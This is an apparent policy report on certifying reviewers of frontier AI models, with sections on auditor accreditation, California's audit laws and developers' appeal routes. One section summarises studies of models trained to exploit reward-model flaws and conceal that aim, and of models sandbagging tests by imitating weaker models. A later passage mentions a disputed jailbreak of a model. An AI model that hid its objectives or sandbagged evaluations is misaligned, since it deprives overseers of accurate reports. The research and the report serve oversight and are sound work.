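Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel named in its documents. At least 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system since 1997.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's implant factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures.

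A US FDA inspector had visited the factory in 2000 and found 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. That visit concerned saline implants and did not uncover the silicone fraud, but it suggests that a tougher inspection would have given TÜV Rheinland reasons to look harder.

The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that they had to do what was necessary if they had evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and two appeal courts held in 2021 that it had.

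A fully independent inspector who announced every visit and never opened the accounts could have missed the same fraud, so the failure can be explained without assuming that TÜV Rheinland ignored the fraud because PIP paid its fee. The newer EU rules require at least one surprise visit every five years, which addresses the problem more directly than a harder examination for inspectors would.

### What inspectors find among licensed accountants

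Accountancy offers a test of credentials on a much larger scale. Licensed accountants lead the audits of American listed companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of their work. The most common measure is the share of inspected audits in which the accountants signed an opinion without enough evidence. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures for the six largest firms.

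| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Small firms did worse. In 2024 inspectors found such deficiencies in an estimated 61 percent of audits at firms that belong to no global network and are inspected only every three years (PCAOB, *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities*, 2025). The PCAOB reported improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025 (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, 2026). Inspectors still found faults in 66 percent of the audits of brokerage firms they examined that year (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

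These rates don't describe audits in general, because the PCAOB mostly picks risky ones to inspect. A deficiency also doesn't mean that a company's accounts were wrong. Only one of the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six firms in 2025 led to corrected accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body. Still, accurate accounts don't show that the auditor had enough evidence to sign.

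Accountants at all these firms hold similar licences, and every firm is paid by the companies it audits, so neither factor explains why BDO's rate was almost seven times Deloitte's. The firms' clients differ, but supervision and resources probably matter too. The PCAOB attributed the improvement in 2024 partly to more training for junior staff, more in-person work and closer review by senior colleagues.

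The sharp fall at the four biggest firms, from 20 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025, may also be partly due to the inspectors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of a fall that large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. It notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private before publication. EY instead attributes the fall to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

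The blog acknowledges that its suspicion is speculative. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports the opposite trend elsewhere. Audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions found more problems at members of the same six networks, with the three-year average rising from 30 to 33 percent. That makes a sudden improvement only in the United States a little harder to believe, though American firms may have invested more. Outsiders can't settle the question because the draft reports are confidential.

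### Competence or independence?

A review protects the public only if the reviewer finds the danger, reports it, and somebody acts on the report. The chance that all three happen is

P(found) × P(reported, if found) × P(acted on, if reported)

Credentials mainly improve reviewers' ability to find faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers find 90 percent of serious faults but report only half of those, and that officials act on every report. The public is then protected from 45 percent of the faults. Finding every fault would raise this only to 50 percent, whereas reporting every fault found would double it to 90 percent. Gujarat's pollution audits were roughly in this position, because measuring pollution is routine but the auditors had very poor incentives to report honestly.

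If reviewers can find only 20 percent of the faults, even perfectly honest reviewers can protect the public from at most 20 percent of them. Testing frontier models is closer to this case. Capable, well-meaning testers have failed to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities reliably and cannot rule out that a model is hiding its faults. The Gujarat result is therefore a strong argument against letting developers choose and pay their reviewers, but it does little to show that independence would be enough.

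Oversight of Silicon Valley Bank, and perhaps of Davis-Besse, failed partly at the third step, where even skilled and honest reviewers can't help if their superiors hesitate.

Random rechecks can improve the first two factors, since a second team may catch incompetent work as well as dishonest work. But the second team must be able to examine the same thing as the first. In Gujarat, it could visit the same chimney about ten days later. For an AI model, the developer would have to preserve the exact version, tools and settings that the first team tested.

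## How could reviewers of frontier models be certified?

Nobody yet has to pass an examination before reviewing a frontier AI model. California has passed two laws that provide for registering AI auditors and officially recognising some of them, and a large group of researchers has proposed a fuller accreditation programme. Neither the laws nor the proposal includes a practical test of whether a reviewer can find problems in a model, but researchers have run exercises that could become one.

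### The skills a review needs

| Skill | What the reviewer does with it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Gets the model to show the most it can do, using good tools, prompts and sometimes extra training | The reviewer mistakes a weak attempt for a weak model |
| Statistics | Decides how many different tests to run and what a clean result rules out | The reviewer counts a thousand runs of one scenario as a thousand tests |
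| Biology and hacking expertise | Judges whether an answer would help a real attacker | An impressive but useless answer looks dangerous, or a useful one looks harmless |
| Information security | Contains the model during tests and checks the protection of its weights | The model attacks an outside system, or somebody steals it |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | Looks for signs of a goal that the model doesn't state | The reviewer has only the model's words and actions to go on |
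| Judging safety cases | Finds the weak step in the developer's argument | Sound test results support a false conclusion |

Some people are good at two or three of these, but hardly anyone is good at all six. A virologist spends years in a laboratory and learns which written instructions would fail in practice. Someone who studies how models work internally spends those years on mathematics and code. Neither career teaches much about protecting a data centre.

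It makes sense to certify individuals in particular skills and to check that each review team has the right combination. Brundage and colleagues would put one lead auditor in charge of each audit and responsible for the whole result, with specialists from other organisations as subcontractors. Otherwise, a biologist might assume that the elicitation team had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, while the elicitation team assumed that the biologist would notice if it hadn't.

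### An accreditation programme

In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose a programme for auditors with a foundational tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as capability evaluation, biosecurity, cybersecurity, information security, alignment (whether a model's aims match its developer's) and control (whether safeguards would hold if those aims didn't match). Organisations could earn accreditation by having qualified staff and quality management systems. People without accreditation could still do limited jobs, such as technical analysis, and learn from them.

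The subject endorsements are more informative than the foundational certificate, which covers audit methods and ethics. A reviewer could hold that certificate without being able to tell whether a model would help someone make a virus. If each review listed its team's endorsements, readers could see when a conclusion about biological weapons came from a team with no endorsement in biology.

The programme would also need a body to withdraw credentials. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American audit firms. It would set standards, fine auditors for serious violations and revoke their accreditation. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, or check whether different auditors draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Because it would be private, it could pay more than the government does,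 which would help it compete with AI companies for the same people.

The government would give final approval to the body's standards. Several governments could appoint and remove its directors so that no single one controlled it, and many directors would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. This precaution seems sensible given the recent upheaval at the PCAOB.

Some of the paper's co-authors worked for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business if audits were required. They also know auditing better than almost anyone else, and stricter standards would bind their own organisations too.

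### California's registry

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to Mondaq, auditors register by submitting their contact details, the laws they audit against, any certifications they hold, a description of their services and a written operating procedure.

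Registration doesn't test an auditor's skill. An incompetent auditor with a well-written procedure could register, and the certifications listed are only those the auditor already has. The registry is still useful because auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so investigators could review an old audit after an accident. Members of the public can also report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general.

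The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work or taking on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An auditing firm cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company.

The rule against auditors taking jobs at companies they have audited became weaker as the bill progressed. According to the official summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), earlier versions barred an auditor from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job during the audit, so an auditor could apparently join the company as soon as the audit ends. The hope of a job offer can lead an auditor to write a more lenient report, even if nobody discusses the job until the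 audit is over.

The definition of a covered audit is also narrow, including only assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Someone who only measures whether a model can write malware may well fall outside it, so the registry could miss many of the people who produce the evidence on dangerous abilities.

### The state's chosen verifiers

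SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier, in which the agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). IVOs must have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain which tests, measures and methods they would use, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must at least consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses.

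An assessed company may pay the IVO at market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The IVO still has an incentive to be lenient, because a strict reviewer could expect to lose the customer. The same incentive distorted pollution audits in Gujarat.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. These procedures must cover false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an organisation's competence. Designated organisations will report each year on their methods and relevant changes to their governance and funding.

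SB 813 comes closer than AB 1405 to testing skill because officials must judge an applicant's competence, though the law doesn't specify how. The agency could accept CVs, or it could give every applicant a model with a known fault and see who finds it. It isn't clear how well the criteria will suit pre-release review, because the law refers to a system or model "in operation".

Neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor, but SB 813 gives them a reason to. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed one of the state's standards is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it. This doesn't necessarily give companies a reason to want a demanding audit.

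On September 18, Newsom brought several dates forward through Executive Order N-9-26.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes criteria and application rules for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Agency sets up the auditor registry | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Unregistered covered audits become illegal | January 1, 2029 | No change |

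Mondaq gives the date for the registry as May 1, 2027 in one passage but as December 1 in its list of deadlines. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* also gives December 1.

The order also convened four outside experts, whose recommendations Newsom released on November 18. Under these, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). IVOs would need a licence, which they could lose for insufficient independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators could start turning these ideas into bills on December 7.

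The wrong criteria would do more harm if the licence were compulsory. A weak voluntary label does limited harm because a careful customer can ignore it. But if the law required every developer to use a licensed IVO, a licence based on CVs would determine who could examine the most dangerous models in the state.

### Illinois, Europe and an ISO standard

Illinois has started by requiring audits rather than by certifying auditors. SB 315 provides for independent compliance audits from the start of 2027, months before California's criteria for IVOs are due. This requirement creates demand for auditors, but it doesn't in itself show which ones are competent. Checking whether a company followed its own rules also takes different skills from working out whether its model is dangerous.

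Under the European code of practice, external evaluators should have significant expertise in the risk they are examining, experience of evaluating models, and adequate information security. For evaluation teams generally, suitable qualifications include, for example, a doctorate, recognised publications or three years of relevant applied work. These are sensible signs of competence, but they are still credentials, and the developer initially decides whether an evaluator has enough of them.

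ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements, including for auditors' competence, to the general rules for such certification bodies. An accreditor can watch the auditors at work as well as read their records, but this checks their skill at auditing management systems rather than testing models.

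| Scheme | Who judges the reviewer | Does it test skill? |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Nobody assesses competence; the agency keeps a register | No |
| California SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency | It could, depending on the criteria due in May 2027 |
| European code | The developer, whose reasoning the AI Office can question | No, it relies on expertise and experience |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certification body, under an accreditor | Partly, for auditing management systems |

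### A model with a planted secret

A practical examination needs a model with a fault that the examiner knows about but the candidate doesn't. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a model with a reward model, a program that scores its answers. Reward models have flaws, which a model can learn to exploit instead of giving good answers.

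The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about 52 such flaws, one of which was that the scorer supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of the flaws. It went on to exploit others it had only read about, which suggests it had learned the general aim of getting high scores. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

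Four teams who knew nothing about the hidden aim then had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause.

| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights and training data | All three found the hidden objective |
| One | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it |

The successful teams searched the training data, provoked the model into behaving in revealing ways and used interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but with only four teams, a success rate of three in four is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 percent. Only one team had restricted access, so the exercise also can't establish whether that team failed because of its access, its skill or bad luck.

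A later study by the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), was less encouraging. One team prepared five models, some of which would sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests, under certain conditions. Another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Talking to the models didn't help much because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one, and methods that examined the models' internals raised false alarms.

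Further training worked better at uncovering the hidden abilities. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to make the sandbagging models perform at full strength. But training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a better score didn't prove that a model had been. Reviewers can still use this method to measure what a model can do.

### Turning the game into an examination

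An examiner could prepare a set of models and plant faults in only some of them. Candidates would get the same access, computing power and time, without knowing how many models were faulty. For each model, they would report whether they had found a fault, what it was and how sure they were. The clean models are essential for identifying candidates who never miss a fault only because they report one in every model.

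The number of models matters a great deal. Suppose candidates pass if at least 80 percent of their verdicts are right, and each verdict is independent of the others. The binomial formula gives their chances:

| Candidate's true accuracy | Chance of passing with 10 models | Chance of passing with 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 38% | 24% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |

Testing candidates on ten models is enough to exclude most guessers, but it is much less effective at excluding mediocre candidates, and doubling the number helps less than one might hope. At three days per model, 20 models would take a team 60 working days, which is too long for a single examination. It would be better to accumulate results over several years, as laboratories do in proficiency testing. Requiring candidates to name the fault would also make lucky guesses much rarer.

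This kind of game suits a team better than an individual. Shorter exercises could test the separate endorsements. A candidate for judging safety cases might have to find four errors planted in a 40-page argument. A biologist could rank a model's answers to laboratory questions, with some answers containing a mistake that would ruin the experiment. For information security, the examiner could leave one route to the internet open in a test environment and see whether the candidate closes it before starting the model.

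A certificate should state what access to the model its holder had in the examination. Some developers might only let reviewers query the model, and a team that passed with the weights and training data hasn't shown that it could find the same fault that way.

### Where the game would mislead

Planted faults can be easier to find than real ones. In the Anthropic game, the training data contained the documents that had taught the model about the flaws, so a team could find the answer by searching the data well. A real developer's data is unlikely to contain a description of the model's secret aim. Candidates who practised on such games might become very good at finding traces left by the examiner, which may not help them find real faults.

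Candidates who know they are being tested will look harder than they might on a routine job, as laboratory staff do when they know which sample is the test. An oversight body could instead ask a developer to include a model with a planted fault in an ordinary review without telling the reviewers, much as the forensic laboratory in Houston gives its analysts invented cases. The developer would learn which reviewers missed the fault, so the oversight body would have to stop it from choosing them for later reviews.

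If a capable team can't reliably pick out models that hide their abilities, as in the sandbagging study, an exam in that skill would fail nearly everyone or pass people who got lucky. It would be more honest to exclude the skill from the certificate and state the exclusion plainly. Otherwise, readers could take "certified in alignment" to mean that the holder can detect a deceptive model, which perhaps nobody can yet.

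If reviewers are tested on models with crude, planted faults, a failure is more informative than a pass. A team that misses most of the faults shouldn't review frontier models alone, but finding them all shows only that a team can find the kinds of fault the examiner thought of. A pass also doesn't show that the team would tell a paying customer about the faults it found.

### A small field with many ties

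Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that make it, so excluding all of them could leave too few reviewers. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Former employees could work on narrow technical questions before they are eligible to lead an audit of their old company.

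Rules from accountancy don't always fit the review of frontier models. Accounting firms often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. A firm that only reviewed frontier models would need at least ten clients to stay within a 10 percent limit, but only six companies signed the White House accord. The firm could take on other work, but then the limit would favour big professional firms over small specialist ones.

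People also move easily between reviewing, government and the developers. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, includes notes on its contributors' new jobs. One member of its writing group had gone to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, which had to help prepare the November recommendations. Dean Ball, an adviser on that report and a co-author of the paper on auditing, had joined OpenAI. These moves show how quickly a strict ban would shrink the pool of reviewers, though there is nothing improper about them.

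Universities are an obvious source of more reviewers. Brundage and colleagues would give students and researchers extra training and pay them to help with audits. They also worry that auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear of lawsuits that could ruin a small firm, so they want limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, while keeping someone liable if a model does harm.

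### Ratings and random assignment

Even with enough reviewers, a developer could look for a lenient one, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". CalMatters reports that in October, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate this, since the claim casts doubt on its own work.

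Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators against criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. The agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The government or a common industry fund could pay the evaluators, so that they wouldn't depend on any one developer for money. California's experts likewise want the state to consider assigning evaluations itself.

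If evaluators are assigned at random, they can't get more work by pleasing developers. With four evaluators in the draw, a lenient one would get about a quarter of the work, however popular it was with developers. But the draw would have to exclude evaluators that have conflicts of interest or lack the right specialists. The field has so few organisations that often only one or two might be left.

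Ratings based on published reasoning would favour evaluators who write well, and might penalise those whose best evidence the developer had redacted. Adding results from proficiency tests would help, because they measure whether an evaluator finds problems. The agency would also have to keep checking evaluators after rating them, since one with a high rating could otherwise move its best people to other work.

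The California experts also propose a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors, which would help fund a public computing service. This could work against their other recommendations because, while audits are voluntary, it would discourage companies from buying them. The surcharge would make more sense if audits were compulsory, but even then a developer would save money by choosing the cheapest auditor unless the state set the fees.

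### The case for waiting

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both of California's laws. It argued that the state would be creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Software companies have an interest in avoiding audits, but the objection isn't only self-serving. SB 813 partly addresses the objection by directing the agency to align its rules with existing standards where practicable and to accept substantially similar audits done for other purposes.

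Certification could also train people in methods that soon stop working. METR's time-horizon test still worked in 2025 but did not give a reliable result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. An examination written in 2025 might have required candidates to run that test correctly, but by the following summer it was more important for reviewers to recognise when its result was unreliable.

Early rules can also protect established organisations. Most people who know enough to write the first examination work for existing evaluators or for the developers, and SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies. These experts could make their usual methods the standard without meaning to exclude anybody. A newcomer with a better way of finding faults might then fail for not using the standard method.

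These objections apply more strongly to certifying reviewers' methods than to testing their results. If the test is to find a fault planted in a model, a newcomer could pass by using an unfamiliar technique. Certificates that last only a year would also help, because reviewers who have to find faults in new models to renew them can't rely for long on older techniques.

Waiting also has a drawback if lawmakers require reviews anyway. Anthropic wants developers to engage a qualified evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, whereas the NRC takes about two years to qualify a nuclear inspector. The first reviewers would therefore have to come from existing organisations, whether or not anyone had tested them. California could give them provisional recognition and use the time before May 2027 to try out an examination on established evaluators and newcomers. If METR and Apollo did no better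 than a team of graduate students, that would suggest either that their experience added little or that the examination failed to measure it.

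## What can a developer appeal, and to whom?

A developer may object to a review because it thinks the testers misread a result, or because it thinks the government has no legal power to restrict the model. Specialists could settle the first dispute in days, but a court would have to settle the second. American developers have no published way to appeal under the voluntary scheme of June 2026, and Congress has exempted export-control orders from most judicial review.

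### Matching the remedy to the decision

A developer could dispute at least eight kinds of decision. No law on frontier models provides remedies for all of them, so the remedies in the table come from other fields.

| Decision | Typical objection | First remedy | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is covered | Its score is below the threshold | Correction of facts | A senior official, then a court |
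| A demand for access | It would expose the weights or trade secrets | A senior official | A court |
| A factual finding | The test was faulty | Correction of facts | An independent technical panel |
| A condition of release | It costs a lot and reduces the risk very little | A senior official | A technical panel |
| An extension | The reviewers have had enough time | A senior official outside the review team | A court |
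| A refusal | The evidence doesn't justify it | A technical panel | A court |
| A withdrawal | The developer has already fixed the fault | A quick hearing with a technical panel | A court |
| The choice of reviewer | The reviewer has a conflict of interest or lacks the right skills | A senior official, before testing starts | A court, after the final decision |

The right to reject a reviewer, in the last row, needs a tight limit, because a developer that can reject reviewers freely will keep doing so until it gets a lenient one. The developer should have to give a specific reason, and the agency should choose the replacement.

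The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 shows why a technical panel would be useful. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two incompatible accounts of the jailbreak behind the June shutdown. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had used it to turn the model into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about.

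Specialists with access to the model and the jailbreak could probably have worked out within days which account was closer to the truth. A judge would have needed such specialists anyway, and the Commerce Department could hardly review its own order impartially.

### How appeals work in other fields

A drug company can appeal a refusal through the FDA's formal dispute resolution process. The appeal goes to the official above the division that made the decision, and the company can then take it further up the hierarchy. The FDA aims to answer each appeal within 30 days. Officials consider only evidence that the division has already seen, so a company with new data has to go back to the division.

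Companies lose most of these appeals, but they sometimes win. In August 2019 the FDA declined to approve golodirsen, Sarepta's drug for a muscle-wasting disease, because of concerns about infections and kidney damage. Sarepta appealed to the head of the Office of New Drugs, who agreed with the company, and the FDA approved the drug that December.

Going to court takes much longer. The FDA also declined in August 2019 to approve Vanda's sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag. Vanda asked for a formal hearing, which the agency refused in 2024. A federal appeals court ruled in August 2025, six years after the first refusal, that the FDA should have held one, but Vanda still did not have approval.

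| Field | Who hears the dispute first | Time limits | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | A more senior FDA official | The FDA aims to answer in 30 days; 60 days to go to court after a final refusal | A new drug stays off the market; an approved one normally stays on it until a hearing |
| Aviation | FAA managers for design disputes; the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) for suspended or revoked certificates | 60 days to go to court; the NTSB must decide emergency cases within 60 days | A new design stays grounded; an existing certificate normally remains valid, except in an emergency |
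| Nuclear licensing | Traditionally a board with legal and technical members | Usually 20 days to demand a hearing; 60 days to go to court | A new plant cannot operate |
| European Commission decisions on AI models | The EU's General Court | Two months, plus ten days | The decision applies unless the court suspends it |
| Notified bodies in the EU | The body's own appeal procedure, then usually national courts | These vary | A new product that needs a certificate stays off the market |

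The NTSB is independent of the FAA and doesn't have to accept the FAA's findings of fact. An appeal to the NTSB normally suspends the FAA's order, but the FAA can make the order take effect immediately by declaring an emergency. A similar rule would be sensible for withdrawing an AI model that is already in use. If every withdrawal had to wait for a hearing, a dangerous product could stay available for years. The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in October 2020 after a large trial had found no benefit, but the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

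The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a technical panel in an appeal. In 2015 NRC staff decided that the safety analysis for two Illinois plants, Byron and Braidwood, did not meet the rules. The plants' owner, Exelon, lost its first appeal and took the case to the agency's top staff official, who appointed a panel of staff who had not made the original decision. The panel sided with Exelon, and the official reversed the finding in September 2016. Using agency staff made the panel quick to set up, but it meant the panel was not independent of the agency.

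Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission must normally give a developer at least ten working days to respond before acting against its model, except in urgent cases. If the Commission has designated the model as posing systemic risk, the developer can ask it to reconsider only after six months, and must have new reasons. A developer can also challenge a decision in the General Court, but cases there typically take about a year and a half. To get the decision suspended in the meantime, the developer must show serious and irreparable harm, and lost sales rarely qualify as such.

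Judges are generally reluctant to overrule regulators' technical judgments. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the US Supreme Court held that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". For drugs and aircraft, federal statutes also require judges to accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. EU judges check whether the facts are accurate and the reasoning is coherent. They leave the Commission some latitude on complex assessments but can review its fines in full.

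In an American court, a developer has better prospects with a dispute over the meaning of a statute than with a technical complaint. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. But they will seldom decide for themselves whether a test was hard enough, so a developer with a technical complaint needs to win it before the case reaches court.

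### Nothing to appeal under a voluntary scheme

American courts generally hear challenges only to final agency decisions that have legal consequences. The NSA director's decision that a model is covered doesn't require the developer to do anything, so a court would probably refuse to hear a challenge to it. The same is true of a request for more time.

In June 2026, OpenAI said it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had no order to challenge in court.

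The think tank argues that such requests, combined with the action against Anthropic, amount to licensing without a statute. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the Fable directive the mandatory preclearance that the June executive order had disclaimed. The directive was closer to a recall, because the model had been on sale for three days, but both critics are right about the practical effect on developers. A formal licensing law would give a refused developer a decision to appeal, but informal pressure can delay a release without producing one.

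### What the export-control law leaves to judges

A developer can appeal an export-control order because the order is compulsory. Under *Part 756*, the Commerce Department's appeal rules, anyone directly harmed by an action of the Bureau of Industry and Security has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau. The under secretary must give a written decision with reasons "within a reasonable time", and that decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it.

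This route would have been awkward for Anthropic because the under secretary would have had to overrule a superior. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the order himself, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, also exempts the department's export-control functions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, with two exceptions for penalty proceedings. A developer therefore cannot ask a judge to set aside an order as "arbitrary and capricious", the usual ground for challenging an unreasonable decision. Moloney (2025) similarly complains that the government's lists of restricted foreign companies often involve long delays, little transparency and limited judicial review.

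The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on procedure, traced the exemption to 1949, when Congress thought export controls would be temporary. In 1991 ACUS recommended repealing the exemption under the law then in force, arguing that judges could give officials wide latitude on foreign policy and still check whether they had followed the statute. Congress nevertheless included the exemption in the 2018 law.

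A company's only remaining claims are that an order is ultra vires, meaning that officials had no power to make it, or that it violates the Constitution.

Courts rarely accept the first argument, that an agency acted beyond its legal authority (ultra vires). Changji Esquel, a textile company, made this argument after the Commerce Department put it on an export-control list over human rights. The company had to show that the department had broken a "clear and mandatory" legal limit, the standard Judge Katsas (2022) addressed in the appeals court's opinion. The court refused to block the listing (MLex, *US appeals court rejects injunction in Changji Esquel Textile case*, 2022). In 2025 the Supreme Court described an ultra vires claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

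Anthropic would have had respectable arguments. Mayer Brown notes that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote use of software as not being an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that one of the rules the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users from particular countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals.

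The government had arguments too. Rozenshtein thinks a model's answers could count as controlled "technology" if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. A foreign laboratory might also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Under ordinary review, a judge would choose the better reading of the statute. In an ultra vires case, the developer must show a much more obvious violation, so the government might win with a plausible but weaker reading.

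No court decided the question. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and chose to work with the government instead of suing, according to Mondaq. Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23. Its Canadian developers could no longer use Fable 5, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", as quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Legion dropped the case, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). The same legal theory therefore remains available for the next model.

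Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows what ordinary court review can do. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk under a different law, which has no such general exemption. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She also found the label arbitrary and capricious (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*).

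Anthropic could have brought its constitutional claims about free speech and due process against an export order, but not its arbitrary-and-capricious claim. It would also have needed evidence of officials' motives, which in the Pentagon case came partly from emails disclosed during the litigation. Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures before issuing her final ruling, which came more than five months after Anthropic sued. A developer restricted for even a few weeks needs at least a temporary ruling much sooner than that.

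### Evidence the developer cannot see

The Commerce Department can show classified evidence to a judge without the company or its lawyers present, so the judge hears only the government's explanation of it. This is a serious problem in a dispute over a model, because if the testers used the wrong settings, a judge may not notice what the developer's engineers would see at once.

Officials have good reasons for secrecy. A finding may reveal a weakness in a power grid, or come from a spy who noticed a foreign government using the model. But in many cases the government could disclose what the model did without revealing how it learned of the danger. It might give the developer's cleared staff the prompts and the model's responses while withholding the name of the targeted system. The staff could then try to reproduce the result.

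ACUS suggested disclosing as much of the evidence as possible, if necessary only to a company's lawyer under a court-approved confidentiality order. If evidence stayed secret during an appeal within the department, the secretary or a delegate would have to read it personally and certify that it justified the decision. British courts sometimes appoint a security-cleared "special advocate" to challenge secret evidence on behalf of the excluded party. The advocate usually can't discuss the evidence with the client after seeing it, so in an AI case the advocate would also need a technical expert.

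The Constitution also guarantees some disclosure. After the president ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a US Navy site, a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the company should have been able to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A developer could rely on that ruling to challenge an export-control order, although it wouldn't help if all the important evidence was classified.

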